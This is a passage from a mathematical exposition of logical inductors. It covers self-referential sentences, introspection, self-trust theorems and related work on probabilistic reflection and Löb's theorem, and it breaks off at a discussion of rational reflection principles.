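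So even a rule that runs in time exponential in n cannot keep picking out mostly true or mostly false sentences from the sequence χ_4, χ_16, χ_256, and so on. The reverse implication fails, because a market can meet the stricter criterion on days 4, 16, 256 and so on but have arbitrary prices on every other day, in which case its prices need not converge.

### The average of two logical inductors

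Scott Garrabrant showed in 2016 that the average of two logical inductors need not be a logical inductor, even though the average of two coherent probability distributions is always coherent. His counterexample uses one market's liar sentences and a second market that has enough computing time to predict them.

Let P be any logical inductor over Peano arithmetic, and let χ_1, χ_2, … be its 0.5-liars. Suppose a program can determine whether χ_n is true in f(n) steps. We can build a second market, Q, the same way as an ordinary logical inductor, but include every trader that runs in time polynomial in f(n). These include all the polynomial-time traders, so Q is also a logical inductor.

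By Paradox Resistance, P prices χ_n at about 50 cents on day n. Q prices it at nearly $1 if it is true and nearly $0 if it is false. Otherwise, a trader that used the f(n) steps needed to determine whether χ_n is true could keep buying true sentences for too little or selling false ones for too much, and so exploit Q.

Averaging the two markets gives a third market, with prices (P_n + Q_n)/2.

| | Price in P | Price in Q | Average price | Profit per share in the averaged market |
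|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ_n is true | 50 cents | $1 | 75 cents | buyer, 25 cents |
| χ_n is false | 50 cents | 0 cents | 25 cents | seller, 25 cents |

A trader in the averaged market buys a share of χ_n when it costs about 75 cents and sells one when it costs about 25. It then waits until the deductive process settles the sentence, and repeats. It may lose a finite amount early on, before the prices come close to the values in the table. After that, every sentence it buys is true and every sentence it sells is false, so each round earns about 25 cents. The trader therefore exploits the averaged market, which means that market is not a logical inductor.

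The trader does not need f(n) steps, because it can read what Q's traders have computed from the average price. A continuous order is also enough. If x is the average price, the trader can order Ind_0.1(x > 0.6) − Ind_0.1(x < 0.4) shares, which means buying one share at 75 cents and selling one at 25 cents. Traders who try to predict liar sentences about their own market's prices spoil their predictions by trading. This trader does not, because χ_n is about the price in P, which orders in the averaged market do not affect.

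Unequal mixtures fail in the same way. If P has weight a and Q has weight 1 − a, true sentences cost about 1 − a/2 and false ones about a/2, so the trader gains a/2 each time. With 90% of the weight on P, true sentences cost 55 cents, false ones cost 45 cents, and the gain is 45 cents. Adding only a little of the stronger market makes the mixture easier to exploit, because the trader can tell from the prices which sentences are true, but the prices hardly move towards the correct values.

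The counterexample depends on prices on day n. In the limit, P and Q agree about every χ_n, because both eventually price it at 1 or 0. SamEisenstat therefore asked, in *SamEisenstat comments on The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, whether mixing the limiting prices of two logical inductors always gives the limiting prices of some logical inductor.

A later comment by SamEisenstat, reporting a conversation with Garrabrant and Michael Dennis, uses a counting argument to show that a mixture of two logical inductors' limiting prices need not be the limit of any logical inductor. Each logical inductor is a computable market, and there are only countably many programs, so only countably many lists of limiting prices exist. But two different lists have uncountably many mixtures, one for each weight between 0 and 1, so most of these mixtures cannot be limits of logical inductors. The comment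 leaves open whether mixtures with rational or computable weights are always such limits.

For any mixture of limits, any finite set of sentences and any margin of error, there is a logical inductor whose limiting prices on those sentences are all within that margin of the mixture. To build one, we add a trader to the usual construction and give it a much larger budget than all the others. This trader buys and sells to keep the prices where we want them.

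Another reader asked whether averaging would still work if the traders in each market could see the other's prices. Garrabrant's counterexample would fail in that setting, because traders in P would see that Q priced χ_n at nearly $1 and would buy it in P, pushing its price there above 50 cents and making the sentence false.

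## What happens to truth-tellers and other self-referential sentences?

A truth-teller is a p-liar turned round. It is a sentence τ_n for which

Γ ⊢ τ_n ↔ (P_n(τ_n) ≥ p),

so a high price on day n makes it true and a low one makes it false. A liar has no price that is exactly right. A truth-teller has two, $1 and $0, and the logical induction criterion does not choose between them. On late days a truth-teller costs close to $1, close to nothing or close to the threshold p, and which of these happens depends on the details of the inductor.

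Garrabrant and colleagues prove Paradox Resistance only for p-liars. The results below about truth-tellers and other sentences apply the same methods to new cases and are not theorems in the 2016 paper.

### Three possible prices

Let p be 0.8, and suppose that τ_n costs between 85 and 95 cents on infinitely many days n. Choose a weight w_n that is 1 when the price is in that range, falls in a straight line to 0 at 82 cents on one side and 98 cents on the other, and is 0 everywhere else. This weight is continuous, so the affine form of provability induction applies to

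w_n − w_n·τ_n.

This expression equals 0 in every consistent world, because either the weight is 0, or the price is above 80 cents and τ_n is therefore true. So w_n·(1 − P_n(τ_n)) must tend to 0. But this product is at least 0.05 whenever the price is between 85 and 95 cents, so the price can be in that range on only finitely many days.

Prices between, say, 5 and 75 cents can occur on only finitely many days, for the opposite reason. If the weight w_n is 1 in this range and falls to 0 before the price reaches 0 or 80 cents, then τ_n is false whenever w_n is positive, so w_n·τ_n equals 0 in every consistent world. So w_n·P_n(τ_n) must tend to 0, but it is at least 0.05 on every day the price is in the range.

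The same reasoning excludes any price range that stays at least a fixed distance from $0, 80 cents and $1, so the only possible limit points of P_n(τ_n) are 0, p and 1.

A price near $0 or $1 is almost exactly right. A price near 80 cents is wrong by at least about 20 cents, as it is for a liar. The price can't be exactly 80 cents every day, because τ_n is true at that price and a trader could keep buying it for 20 cents less than it is worth. If the price tends to 80 cents, Recurring Unbiasedness implies that the share of truth-tellers that are true comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often. The price must then keep falling just below the threshold and rising back.

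### A rule for any set of prices

The argument works for any sentence σ_n that is true exactly when its price on day n lies in a set S, where S is made up of finitely many intervals with fractions as endpoints. Call a price a boundary point of S if every band around it, however narrow, contains prices inside S and prices outside S. Then the only possible limit points of P_n(σ_n) are:

- the boundary points of S;
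- 1, if prices just below $1 make the sentence true;
- 0, if prices just above 0 make the sentence false.

This is because, for any other price x, all prices close to x give σ_n the same truth value, so a continuous weight can pick out a band around x in which σ_n is always true or always false. Provability induction then pushes the price towards $1 if σ_n is true in that band and towards $0 if it is false, so the price cannot keep returning to x.

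| σ_n is true exactly when its price is | Possible limit points |
|---|---|
| below 80 cents (a liar) | 0.8 |
| 80 cents or more (a truth-teller) | 0, 0.8, 1 |
| strictly between 30 and 60 cents | 0, 0.3, 0.6 |
| at most 30 cents, or at least 60 | 0.3, 0.6, 1 |
| exactly 50 cents | 0, 0.5 |
| anything at all | 1 |

For S = (0.3, 0.6), a price of 45 cents makes the sentence true, so a buyer gains 55 cents. At 10 cents it is false and a seller gains 10 cents, a gain that shrinks to zero only as the price does. At $1 it is also false and a seller gains the whole dollar, so 1 is not on the list.

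Prices for the sentence that is true only at exactly 50 cents could tend to 50 cents, although it looks as if the sentence should always cost nothing. This could happen if the misses were tiny enough and the price hit exactly 50 often enough that the share of true sentences kept returning to about a half. A trader can sell at 49.9 and 50.1 cents and sell nothing at exactly 50, but because its order is continuous, it must sell less and less as the price approaches 50. It therefore gains almost nothing from a tiny miss.

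The rule always leaves at least one possibility. If it excludes both 0 and 1, low prices make the sentence true and high prices make it false, so S has a boundary point between them. The liar is the simplest example.

### Several clearing prices on one day

When a trader bets on a liar, it buys at low prices and sells at high ones, so its demand falls as the price rises. For the 0.8-truth-teller the profitable bets go the other way. A ramp trader now has demand

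Ind_0.01(x > 0.8) − Ind_0.01(x < 0.8),

which is −1 up to 79 cents, rises through zero at 80 cents, and is +1 from 81 cents up. The market clears at 80 cents, where the trader does nothing. It also clears at $1 and at 0, where the trader still trades but cannot profit.

These are all fixed points in the sense of the Fixed Point Lemma, which guarantees that there is at least one but not that there is only one. Adding a standing order from another trader gives:

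| Other trader | Prices at which the market clears |
|---|---|
| None | 0, 80 cents, $1 |
| Always sells 0.3 shares | 0, 80.3 cents, $1 |
| Always buys 0.3 shares | 0, 79.7 cents, $1 |
| Always sells 1.5 shares | 0 |
| Always buys 1.5 shares | $1 |

A small sell order raises the middle price, because demand has to rise to offset it and demand rises with price. A large sell order removes every clearing price except 0. With the liar, a trader who sold 1.5 shares a day also forced the price to 0, but this made the sentence true and the trader lost $1.50. A price of 0 makes the truth-teller false, so the seller loses nothing. Budgeter counts $1.50 as at risk until the deductive process refutes τ_n, and then the seller gets its budget back. A trader can therefore keep pushing truth-tellers to 0 or $1 without losing money, so the market has no way to remove such influence.

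When several prices clear the market, MarketMaker takes the first one it finds. If only the ramp trader is active, MarketMaker prices τ_n at $0 if it tries 0 first and at $1 if it tries 1 first. Garrabrant and colleagues do not specify the order of the fractions or the order of the traders, which determines each trader's weight.

A forum discussion, *logical inductors in multistable situations*, raised the same question about quantities instead of sentences. Suppose a quantity equals f(x), where x is the inductor's own expected value for it that day and f is a continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself. If f(x) = 3x² − 2x³, for example, expected values of 0, 1/2 and 1 are all correct, and if f(x) = x, every value in the interval is correct. The questioner noted that traders cannot make money at any of these fixed points, and asked whether the inductor's answer depends on its implementation.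 The reply was that it does, because the criterion requires no particular answer and the algorithm's answer varies with the weights it gives to different programs.

### Building an inductor for each value

We can also design inductors that keep the prices of the 0.8-truth-tellers near any one of the three values we choose, assuming that the deductive process lists τ_n or its negation on day n + 1, when the price that settles it is already known.

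To make prices tend to $1, we can restrict MarketMaker's search to lists that price τ_n at 90 cents or more. Brouwer's theorem still guarantees a fixed point, but the price may now stop at 90 cents while traders still want to sell. Since τ_n is true at that price, they lose 10 cents on each share they sell. They may show a paper profit until the next day, but their budgets keep it bounded. So no efficient trader exploits the market, and since the price never drops below 90 cents, it must tend to $1. Restricting the search to prices of at most 70 cents makes the price tend to 0 instead.

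To keep the price of τ_n near 80 cents, the market first holds it at exactly 80 cents and finds clearing prices for all other sentences. If traders then want to sell τ_n, the market leaves its price unchanged, which makes τ_n true and the sales unprofitable. If they want to buy, the market makes τ_n false by lowering its price so slightly that they still want to buy.

A designer can even switch methods from day to day, with prices near $1 on even days and near 0 on odd ones. The daily prices of truth-tellers then never converge. (In Saul Kripke's theory of truth, a truth-teller can likewise be true, false or neither in different fixed points, according to *Modal definability in Kripke's theory of truth* (2024).)

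### Truth-tellers about provability

A truth-teller behaves very differently if we replace "has a high price" with "is provable". In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that H is provable, even though it might seem that H could consistently be either provable or unprovable.

Here □θ means "Γ proves θ". By Löb's theorem, if Γ proves □θ → θ, then Γ proves θ. H is equivalent to □H, so Γ proves □H → H and therefore proves H.

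The proof needs three facts about provability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists for Peano arithmetic. First, if Γ proves A, it also proves □A. Second, Γ proves that if A → B and A are both provable, then so is B. Third, Γ proves □A → □□A. The diagonal lemma then gives a sentence L equivalent to □L → θ.

1. Reason inside Γ and suppose □L. Because L is provably equivalent to □L → θ, that conditional is provable too.
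2. From □L we also get □□L. Combining the two proofs gives □θ.
3. By assumption □θ implies θ, so θ follows.
4. Γ has now proved □L → θ, which is equivalent to L. So Γ proves L, and therefore □L.
5. From □L and □L → θ, Γ proves θ.

A logical inductor's price for H therefore converges to $1, as it does for every theorem.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which a program can search exhaustively. If the limits grow fast enough with k, Löb's argument shows that sentences equivalent to "I have a proof within the kth limit" are provable, and therefore true, from some k on. These sentences are as easy to check in principle as truth-tellers about prices. So although a program can compute prices and no program can decide provability in general, that difference doesn't explain why prices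 behave differently.

### Löb's theorem with probabilities

Maurmann (2014), in *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, tried to use a probabilistic Löb's theorem to determine which value truth-tellers take. The paper uses a theory by Paul Christiano and colleagues that has a symbol P for its own probabilities. If a sentence φ has probability above a, the theory gives probability 1 to "P(φ) > a", and if φ has probability below a, it gives probability 1 to "P(φ) < a".

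A truth-teller G can be written as a sentence equivalent to P(G) > a. If G's probability is above a, the theory assigns probability 1 to "P(G) > a" and therefore to G. If G's probability is below a, the theory assigns probability 0 to both. G's probability can therefore only be 0, a or 1, the same three values as for a logical inductor.

To narrow them down, Maurmann imitated Löb's proof with a sentence L equivalent to "if P(L) > 0, then P(θ) = 1". Suppose L has positive probability. The theory then assigns probability 1 to "P(L) > 0", so it assigns positive probability to "P(θ) = 1". In this theory that can happen only if θ has probability 1. So if L has positive probability, θ has probability 1, which is the statement L is equivalent to.

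The next step in Löb's proof is to conclude that L is provable. Here that would require the theory to assign probability 1 to the condition on L, which it can't do. It assigns probability 1 to a fact about its probabilities only if the fact stays true under every small enough change to them. The condition on L can hold because P(L) is exactly 0, and then the slightest increase in P(L) may make the condition false. Whenever θ has a probability below 1, L has probability 0 even though its condition holds. Changing strict inequalities to non-strict ones doesn't repair the proof, because one step needs "P(L) is high" to be a strict inequality and a later step needs it to be non-strict.

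An earlier post, *probabilistic löb theorem*, gives a counterexample that rules out a probabilistic Löb's theorem for a large class of theories. Let F be a contradiction. A theory that can prove its probabilities for F and not-F add up to 1 can also prove that F has probability below 0.8. It can therefore prove "if P(F) ≥ 0.8, then F", because the "if" part is false. A probabilistic Löb's theorem would then let the theory prove F.

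The example carries over to logical inductors. On a late enough day n, "0 = 1" costs less than 80 cents, and Γ can prove this by tracing the pricing program. So Γ proves "if P_n(0 = 1) ≥ 0.8, then 0 = 1" without proving that 0 = 1. The post *Comparing Payor & Löb* explains the failure more intuitively by noting that we can be confident our belief about a claim is accurate because we think the claim is very unlikely.

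A related result, Payor's lemma, is more likely to carry over to probabilities. It states that if Γ proves □(□x → x) → x, then Γ proves x. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* proves a version in which □ means "has probability above c". The proof assumes that theorems have probability 1 and that if φ provably implies ψ, then φ is provably no more probable than ψ. The paper leaves open whether these assumptions are consistent with the other laws of probability in a theory that can refer to its own probabilities. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* argues that the lemma holds in the theory of Christiano and colleagues, though its author later called the framing "somewhat confused".

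Payor's lemma doesn't help with truth-tellers. For a truth-teller, □x → x is already a theorem, so □(□x → x) is one too, and the lemma's condition holds only if we can already prove x.

But the lemma suggests a different sentence, for which a logical inductor has fewer possible prices. Let x_n be true exactly when y_n costs more than 80 cents on day n, where y_n is the sentence "if x_n costs more than 80 cents on day n, then x_n". Suppose x_n costs less than 75 cents on infinitely many days. On those days the "if" part of y_n is false, so y_n is true and its price tends to $1. That makes x_n true, so its price also tends to $1, which contradicts the supposition. The same argument works for any price a fixed distance below 80 cents. If x_n costs clearly more than 80 cents, it has the same truth value as y_n, so y_n costs about the same, x_n is true, and its price must again approach $1.

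So the price of x_n cannot go to 0, and its only possible limit points are 0.8 and 1. The lemma would rule out 0.8, but it requires that the price of x_n never exceed the price of y_n, a sentence that x_n implies. A logical inductor's daily prices meet this requirement only approximately, and when the price of x_n is near 0.8, even a tiny violation can make x_n false.

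## What does the inductor believe about its own present and future prices?

Self-referential sentences are a special case of sentences about the inductor's prices. On day n, the inductor also has to price plainer ones, such as "φ costs more than 70 cents today" or "φ will cost more than 70 cents on day 2n". Its prices for these sentences are its beliefs about its own beliefs. In the long run it becomes sure of true statements about its current prices, meaning that it prices them at nearly $1, as long as they leave a small margin for error. Liar sentences show why the margin is necessary.

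### Why exact self-knowledge is impossible

Suppose a reasoner gives each sentence φ a probability P(φ), obeys the laws of probability, and always knows exactly what its probabilities are. In particular:

- if P(φ) is below 0.8, it gives probability 1 to "P(φ) < 0.8";
- if P(φ) is 0.8 or more, it gives probability 0 to "P(φ) < 0.8".

Let χ be a sentence provably equivalent to "P(χ) < 0.8". If P(χ) is below 0.8, the reasoner is certain of "P(χ) < 0.8" and therefore of χ, so P(χ) is 1. If P(χ) is 0.8 or more, the reasoner gives probability 0 to "P(χ) < 0.8" and therefore to χ, so P(χ) is 0. Both cases lead to a contradiction. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) gives this proof for a threshold of 0.5. The proof uses very little probability theory beyond the fact that provably equivalent sentences have equal probabilities.

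A much weaker kind of self-knowledge can also lead to contradiction. In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) study a formal theory about the probabilities of sentences that may themselves mention probability. One of its rules allows concluding that P(φ) = 1 once the theory has proved φ. They show that adding the axiom "if P(φ) = 1, then 'P(φ) = 1' also has probability 1" makes the theory inconsistent. The proof uses a sentence λ equivalent to "P(λ) is not 1".

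1. The theory proves "if P(λ) = 1, then not λ", so by the rule this conditional has probability 1.
2. Suppose P(λ) = 1. By the added axiom, "P(λ) = 1" has probability 1, and by step 1 so does "not λ". A sentence and its negation can't both have probability 1, so the theory proves that P(λ) is not 1.
3. This is equivalent to λ, so the theory has proved λ. By the rule, P(λ) = 1, which contradicts step 2.

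Step 3 applies the rule to a sentence whose proof relies on the added axiom. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that the principle could therefore still be true of some assignment of probabilities, as long as the theory doesn't treat it as an axiom. They also show that the theory can't consistently include "if P(φ) is below 1, then it is certain that P(φ) is below 1". But it can include the converse of the first axiom, "if it is certain that P(φ) = 1, then P(φ) = 1".

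The limiting prices of a logical inductor obey the laws of probability and are exactly right about every daily price. Γ proves or refutes each sentence of the form "P_n(φ) < 0.8", so the sentence's limiting price is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. This causes no contradiction, because the daily prices and the limiting prices are different numbers. But the limiting prices cannot be exactly right about themselves. A formula of arithmetic can define them, so the diagonal lemma gives a liar sentence about its own limiting price, and Campbell-Moore's proof applies.

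### Introspection with a margin

Garrabrant and colleagues' Introspection theorem describes what the inductor knows about its prices on the day it sets them. Take an e.c. sequence φ_1, φ_2, …, and choose two bounds a_n and b_n for each day, which may depend continuously on the prices so far. Let ψ_n be the sentence "a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n". Finally, choose an e.c. sequence of positive margins δ_n that tends to 0. Then there are errors ε_n, also tending to 0, such that for every n:

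- if P_n(φ_n) is between a_n + δ_n and b_n − δ_n, then P_n(ψ_n) > 1 − ε_n;
- if P_n(φ_n) is at most a_n − δ_n or at least b_n + δ_n, then P_n(ψ_n) < ε_n.

Suppose the bounds are 70 and 90 cents and the margin is 1/n. On day 100 the margin is 1 cent. If φ_100 costs 75 cents, the theorem guarantees a high price for the true sentence "φ_100 costs between 70 and 90 cents". If φ_100 costs 70.5 cents, the theorem guarantees nothing about the sentence's price, even though the sentence is still true. On day 1,000 the margin is a tenth of a cent, so the guarantee applies at a price of 70.5 cents. We can make the margin shrink as fast as we like, provided a program can write it down in polynomial time. The errors ε_n depend on this choice, and the theorem puts no bound on how slowly they shrink.

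The proof uses the affine form of provability induction. Let w_n be a weight that is 0 whenever φ_n costs a_n or less, or b_n or more, rises in a straight line over a band of width δ_n inside each bound, and is 1 in between. In every consistent world,

w_n·(1 − ψ_n) = 0,

because either the weight is 0 or ψ_n is true. So w_n·(1 − P_n(ψ_n)) tends to 0. On days when the price is inside the bounds by more than δ_n, the weight is 1, and P_n(ψ_n) must be close to 1. For prices outside the bounds, the proof uses a weight that is positive only when ψ_n is false, and P_n(ψ_n) must be close to 0.

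Without the margin, the weight would have to jump from 0 to 1 at each bound, which provability induction does not allow. Other consistent forms of introspection are restricted in a similar way. Campbell-Moore notes in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015) that Christiano and colleagues avoid the contradiction by requiring introspection only for open intervals.

### What the inductor knows about a liar's price

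Let χ_n be the 0.8-liar for day n. By Paradox Resistance, its price that day is close to 80 cents, and the inductor assigns high probability to this. The table gives approximate prices, on a late day n, for sentences about that day's price of χ_n.

| Sentence about the price of χ_n on day n | Price of this sentence on day n |
|---|---|
| It is below 79 cents | 0 |
| It is between 79 and 81 cents | $1 |
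| It is above 81 cents | 0 |
| It is below 80 cents | 80 cents |
| It is 80 cents or more | 20 cents |

The first three rows follow from the Introspection theorem, since 80 cents is well away from 79 and 81. The band around 80 cents can also shrink with n. From some day on, the price of χ_n is within 2^−n of 80 cents, so applying the theorem with margins of 2^−n shows that the inductor is nearly sure the price is within 2·2^−n of 80 cents.

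The Introspection theorem doesn't determine the price of the sentence "χ_n's price is below 80 cents", because χ_n's price stays within the theorem's margin around 80 cents. But this sentence is provably equivalent to χ_n, and provability induction makes the prices of provably equivalent sentences converge. The sentence is therefore also priced at about 80 cents, and its negation at about 20.

The margin is what lets the inductor avoid Campbell-Moore's contradiction. The proof assumes a reasoner that becomes certain of "P(χ) < 0.8" whenever P(χ) is even slightly below 0.8. The inductor becomes nearly sure of it only if the price is below 0.8 by more than the margin, and on late days the price of χ_n is never that low.

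Garrabrant and colleagues compare an inductor pricing a sentence about its own price to a person whose friend has a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that at 10 a.m. tomorrow you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. You can settle very close to 80%, know that you are there, and still be unable to tell whether the scanner will show a probability below 80%.

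### Expected current prices

Instead of asking whether a price is below some bound, we can ask what the inductor expects the price to be. Let X be a quantity between 0 and 1 that Γ can describe, such as the output of a program. Garrabrant and colleagues define its expected value on day n from the prices of n sentences:

E_n(X) = [P_n("X > 0") + P_n("X > 1/n") + … + P_n("X > (n−1)/n")] / n.

For example, suppose the inductor is sure on day 1,000 that X is 0.73. The 730 sentences from "X > 0" to "X > 0.729" cost $1 and the rest cost nothing, so the expected value is 0.73. A more familiar formula multiplies each possible value of X by the price of the sentence "X is roughly this value" and adds the results. But if the inductor hasn't yet learned that X has only one value, several of those sentences could have high prices, and the total could exceed 1. The definition above always gives a number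 between 0 and 1.

The price P_n(φ_n) is itself a quantity of this kind. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every e.c. sequence,

P_n(φ_n) − E_n("P_n(φ_n)") tends to 0.

The inductor's expected value for today's price is close to the actual price. The proof compares a number, today's price, with the quantity that the expression "P_n(φ_n)" describes. Their difference is 0 in every consistent world, so a version of provability induction for expected values gives the result. The result needs no margin because the quantity being estimated varies continuously with the price, whereas the answer to "is it below 80 cents?" jumps as the price crosses 80 cents.

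The 0.8-liar's expected price is therefore about 80 cents. On day 1,000, if that is late enough, the 800 sentences from "the price is above 0" to "the price is above 79.9 cents" each cost nearly $1. The only sentence the inductor can't settle is "the price is above 80 cents". It costs at most about 20 cents and counts for a thousandth of the total, so it changes the expected price by at most about 0.02 cents.

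### Expected future prices

Garrabrant and colleagues use a deferral function f to specify which later day's price a sentence refers to. For each day n, f(n) must be later than n, and a program must be able to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). The functions n + 1, n² + 1 and 2^n all qualify. A function that gives n + 1 if the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is even and n + 2 if it is odd presumably does not qualify, because its values are too small to allow enough time to compute the digit's parity.

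The No Expected Net Update theorem relates today's price to the price on day f(n). For every deferral function f and every e.c. sequence,

P_n(φ_n) − E_n("P_f(n)(φ_n)") tends to 0.

Suppose φ_n is the sentence "the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is a 7", and f(n) is so late that the digit is known by then. On day n, the inductor gives the later price a 10% chance of being near $1 and a 90% chance of being near $0. The expected later price is therefore 10 cents, which is also what the sentence costs today. If the inductor knew that a sentence was going to cost 60 cents on day f(n), it would already price it at about 60 cents.

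Ordinary probability theory has a similar rule for evidence. If a detective may find a fingerprint tomorrow, today's probability that Miss Scarlet is the murderer is the average of the probabilities with and without the fingerprint, weighted by the chance of each outcome. The detective therefore can't expect the probability to move in a particular direction. A logical inductor changes its prices because it receives more proofs and computes for longer, but it can't expect these changes to go in a particular direction either.

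The proof starts on day f(n), when the price of φ_n is close to the inductor's expected value for that price, by the theorem about current prices. So a package that combines one share of φ_n with a debt equal to the day-f(n) price of φ_n is worth about nothing on that day. By Preemptive Learning, which also holds for expected values, the package must already be worth about nothing on day n. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling it on day n and closing the position on day f(n).

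Traders need to recognise day f(n) when it arrives, so f(n) must be computable by then. They also need to refer to that day in advance. If f(n) is 2^(2^n), it has too many digits to write out on day n, so the sentence describes the day by giving the program for f and the number n.

### Trusting the later price

No Expected Net Update is too weak to count as trust. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a reasoner that thinks φ is 50% likely and expects to find out the truth later. It is certain that its later probability for φ will be 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. Its expected later probability is still 50%, so it satisfies No Expected Net Update.

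The Self-Trust theorem rules this out for logical inductors. Choose thresholds p_n and e.c. positive widths δ_n, and let

α_n = Ind_δ_n(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n).

This weight is 0 if the later price is at or below the threshold and rises to 1 as the price exceeds it by δ_n. Counting φ_n as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, the theorem is:

E_n(α_n·φ_n) ≥ p_n·E_n(α_n) − ε_n, where ε_n tends to 0.

If E_n(α_n) isn't close to 0, we can divide by it. The theorem then implies that, given that the price of φ_n on day f(n) will exceed p_n, the inductor assigns φ_n a probability of roughly p_n or more, even if its price today is low. If E_n(α_n) tends to 0, so that the inductor doesn't expect the later price to exceed p_n, the theorem gives no useful lower bound on this conditional probability.

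The perverse reasoner fails this test. With a threshold of 0.9, it gives α a 50% chance of being 1, so the right-hand side is 0.45 before the error term. But φ is false whenever α is 1, so the left-hand side is 0.

To see why the theorem holds, consider a contract that delivers α_n shares of φ_n in return for p_n dollars a share, payable on day f(n). When that day comes, the prices determine α_n, and the contract is worth about

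α_n·(P_f(n)(φ_n) − p_n).

This can't be negative, because α_n is positive only when the price of φ_n is above p_n. By Preemptive Learning, the contract's value on day n can't be far below zero either. The valuation on day f(n) uses provability induction with α_n as a weight, so α_n has to depend continuously on the prices.

A related theorem replaces the inequality with an approximate equation. For any weight w that depends continuously on the prices up to day f(n) and stays between 0 and 1,

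E_n(w·φ_n) − E_n(w·P_f(n)(φ_n)) tends to 0.

For example, if w picks out later prices near 60 cents, the inductor gives φ_n a probability of about 60% conditional on a later price in that range, again provided that its probability for such a price doesn't go to zero.

A formal theory cannot in general prove the corresponding principle about its own proofs, "if this theory proves a sentence, then the sentence is true." For "0 = 1", the principle amounts to the theory's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents it from proving. Garrabrant and colleagues show that for every computable function g, however fast it grows, a logical inductor's day-n price for "Γ has no proof of a contradiction with g(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n increases. But if Γ is Peano arithmetic, it neither proves nor refutes the unrestricted sentence "Γ is consistent", so the limiting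 price of that sentence lies strictly between 0 and 1.

### A liar about a later day

The Self-Trust theorem would be simpler if it replaced the ramp with a plain condition such as "φ_n will cost at least p_n". But that version is false. Let φ_n be a delayed 0.5-liar, a sentence provably equivalent to

P_f(n)(φ_n) < 0.5.

On day f(n), the sentence is an ordinary liar, so its price is about 50 cents. By No Expected Net Update, its price is already about 50 cents on day n.

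Now suppose that φ_n will cost at least 50 cents on day f(n). This makes φ_n false, so Γ refutes the sentence "φ_n is true and will cost at least 50 cents on day f(n)". By provability induction, the price of this combined sentence on day n tends to 0. The supposition alone is equivalent to "not φ_n" and costs about 50 cents. So the probability of φ_n given the supposition is about 0/0.5 = 0, even though the supposition is that the inductor later assigns φ_n a probability of at least 50%.

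Sharp self-trust would require the combined sentence to cost at least half as much as the supposition, or about 25 cents, but its price tends to 0.

| Supposition about the price of φ_n on day f(n) | Probability of φ_n on day n |
|---|---|
| It will be 50 cents or more | 0 |
| It will be below 50 cents | 1 |
| It will be close to 50 cents (a weight that fades out on both sides) | 0.5 |
| It will be above 40 cents (a ramp from 40 to 45 cents) | 0.5 |

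In the last two rows, the weight is 1 for all prices near 50 cents. The inductor already expects such a price, so the supposition adds nothing and φ_n remains about 50% likely. If the ramp instead starts at 50 cents and is 1 cent wide, the later price is so close to 50 cents that the weight is nearly 0. Both sides of the Self-Trust inequality are then nearly 0, so it holds trivially.

Garrabrant and colleagues attribute the low probability in the first row to the precision of the supposition, not to the inductor distrusting its later price. Supposing that the later price will be at least 50 cents, with an exact cutoff, specifies which side of the cutoff the price falls on, which traders on day f(n) can't work out in time. That information settles whether this sentence is true, so a reasoner who has it can do better than its later self did without it. The ramp gives the inductor only limited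 precision, so it has no such advantage.

### Reflection in philosophy

Philosophers have debated self-trust under the name of reflection. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person's present and future probabilities should satisfy

Pr_now(φ | Pr_later(φ) = a) = a

whenever the left-hand side is defined. The vertical bar means "given that". So if you learned that next week you would think rain 70% likely, you should think it 70% likely now.

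Spohn (2023) explains the appeal of this principle by comparing your future self to an expert. You should defer to your future self if it will have gathered more evidence. But a future self can also be worse informed, because it has forgotten things or is tired, drugged or prejudiced. In a standard example that Cieśliński and colleagues repeat, you know that tomorrow you will take a drug that makes you confident you can fly. Knowing this shouldn't make you more confident today that you can fly.

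A logical inductor is protected from some such failures. If its prices on days f(1), f(2), f(3), … kept going wrong in a way that an efficient trader could predict, the trader would exploit them. The prices can still be wrong on a single day, because the Self-Trust theorem only covers what happens as n grows.

Spohn also mentions the iteration principle, which he and Michael Goldstein proposed before van Fraassen's paper and which is almost equivalent to reflection. In its simplest form, it requires your present probability to equal your expected future probability. An inductor satisfies this approximately, by No Expected Net Update. The perverse reasoner shows that applying the principle to φ alone isn't enough to give reflection. We must instead apply it to the sentence "φ is true and my later probability for φ is a". If the later self knows its own probabilities exactly, it gives this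 sentence probability a when its probability for φ is a, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the possible later probabilities gives van Fraassen's principle. Exact self-knowledge fails for liars, and the proof of Self-Trust replaces it with approximate knowledge and ramps.

Campbell-Moore shows that deferring to an expert with a sharp threshold is inconsistent, whoever the expert is. Suppose reasoner A defers to expert B, meaning that A's probability for a sentence is at least one half conditional on B's being at least one half, and below one half conditional on B's being below one half. Let π be a sentence equivalent to "B's probability for π is below one half".

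If A gives π a positive probability, we can condition on B's probability for π being below one half. This condition is equivalent to π, so A's conditional probability for π is 1, when it should be below one half. If A gives π probability 0, we can condition on B's probability being at least one half. This condition is equivalent to "not π", so A's conditional probability for π is 0, when it should be at least one half. B could be A's future self, a weather forecaster or the objective chances. The proof fails for ramps, because no ramp is equivalent to π or to its negation.

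Cieśliński and colleagues prove that the version of van Fraassen's principle in which "now" and "later" are the same time is inconsistent with their theory. The proof uses a sentence equivalent to "my probability is below 1". They argue that this is also a problem for the original principle, because a person who learns nothing in the meantime may have the same probabilities at both times.

### A paradox that needs almost no reflection

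Schechter's *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles* starts from a principle about ideally rational probabilities instead of future ones. Let Cr(A) be the probability, or credence, that an ideally rational thinker would give to A. Rational reflection requires the rational credence in A, conditional on Cr(A) = r, to be r.

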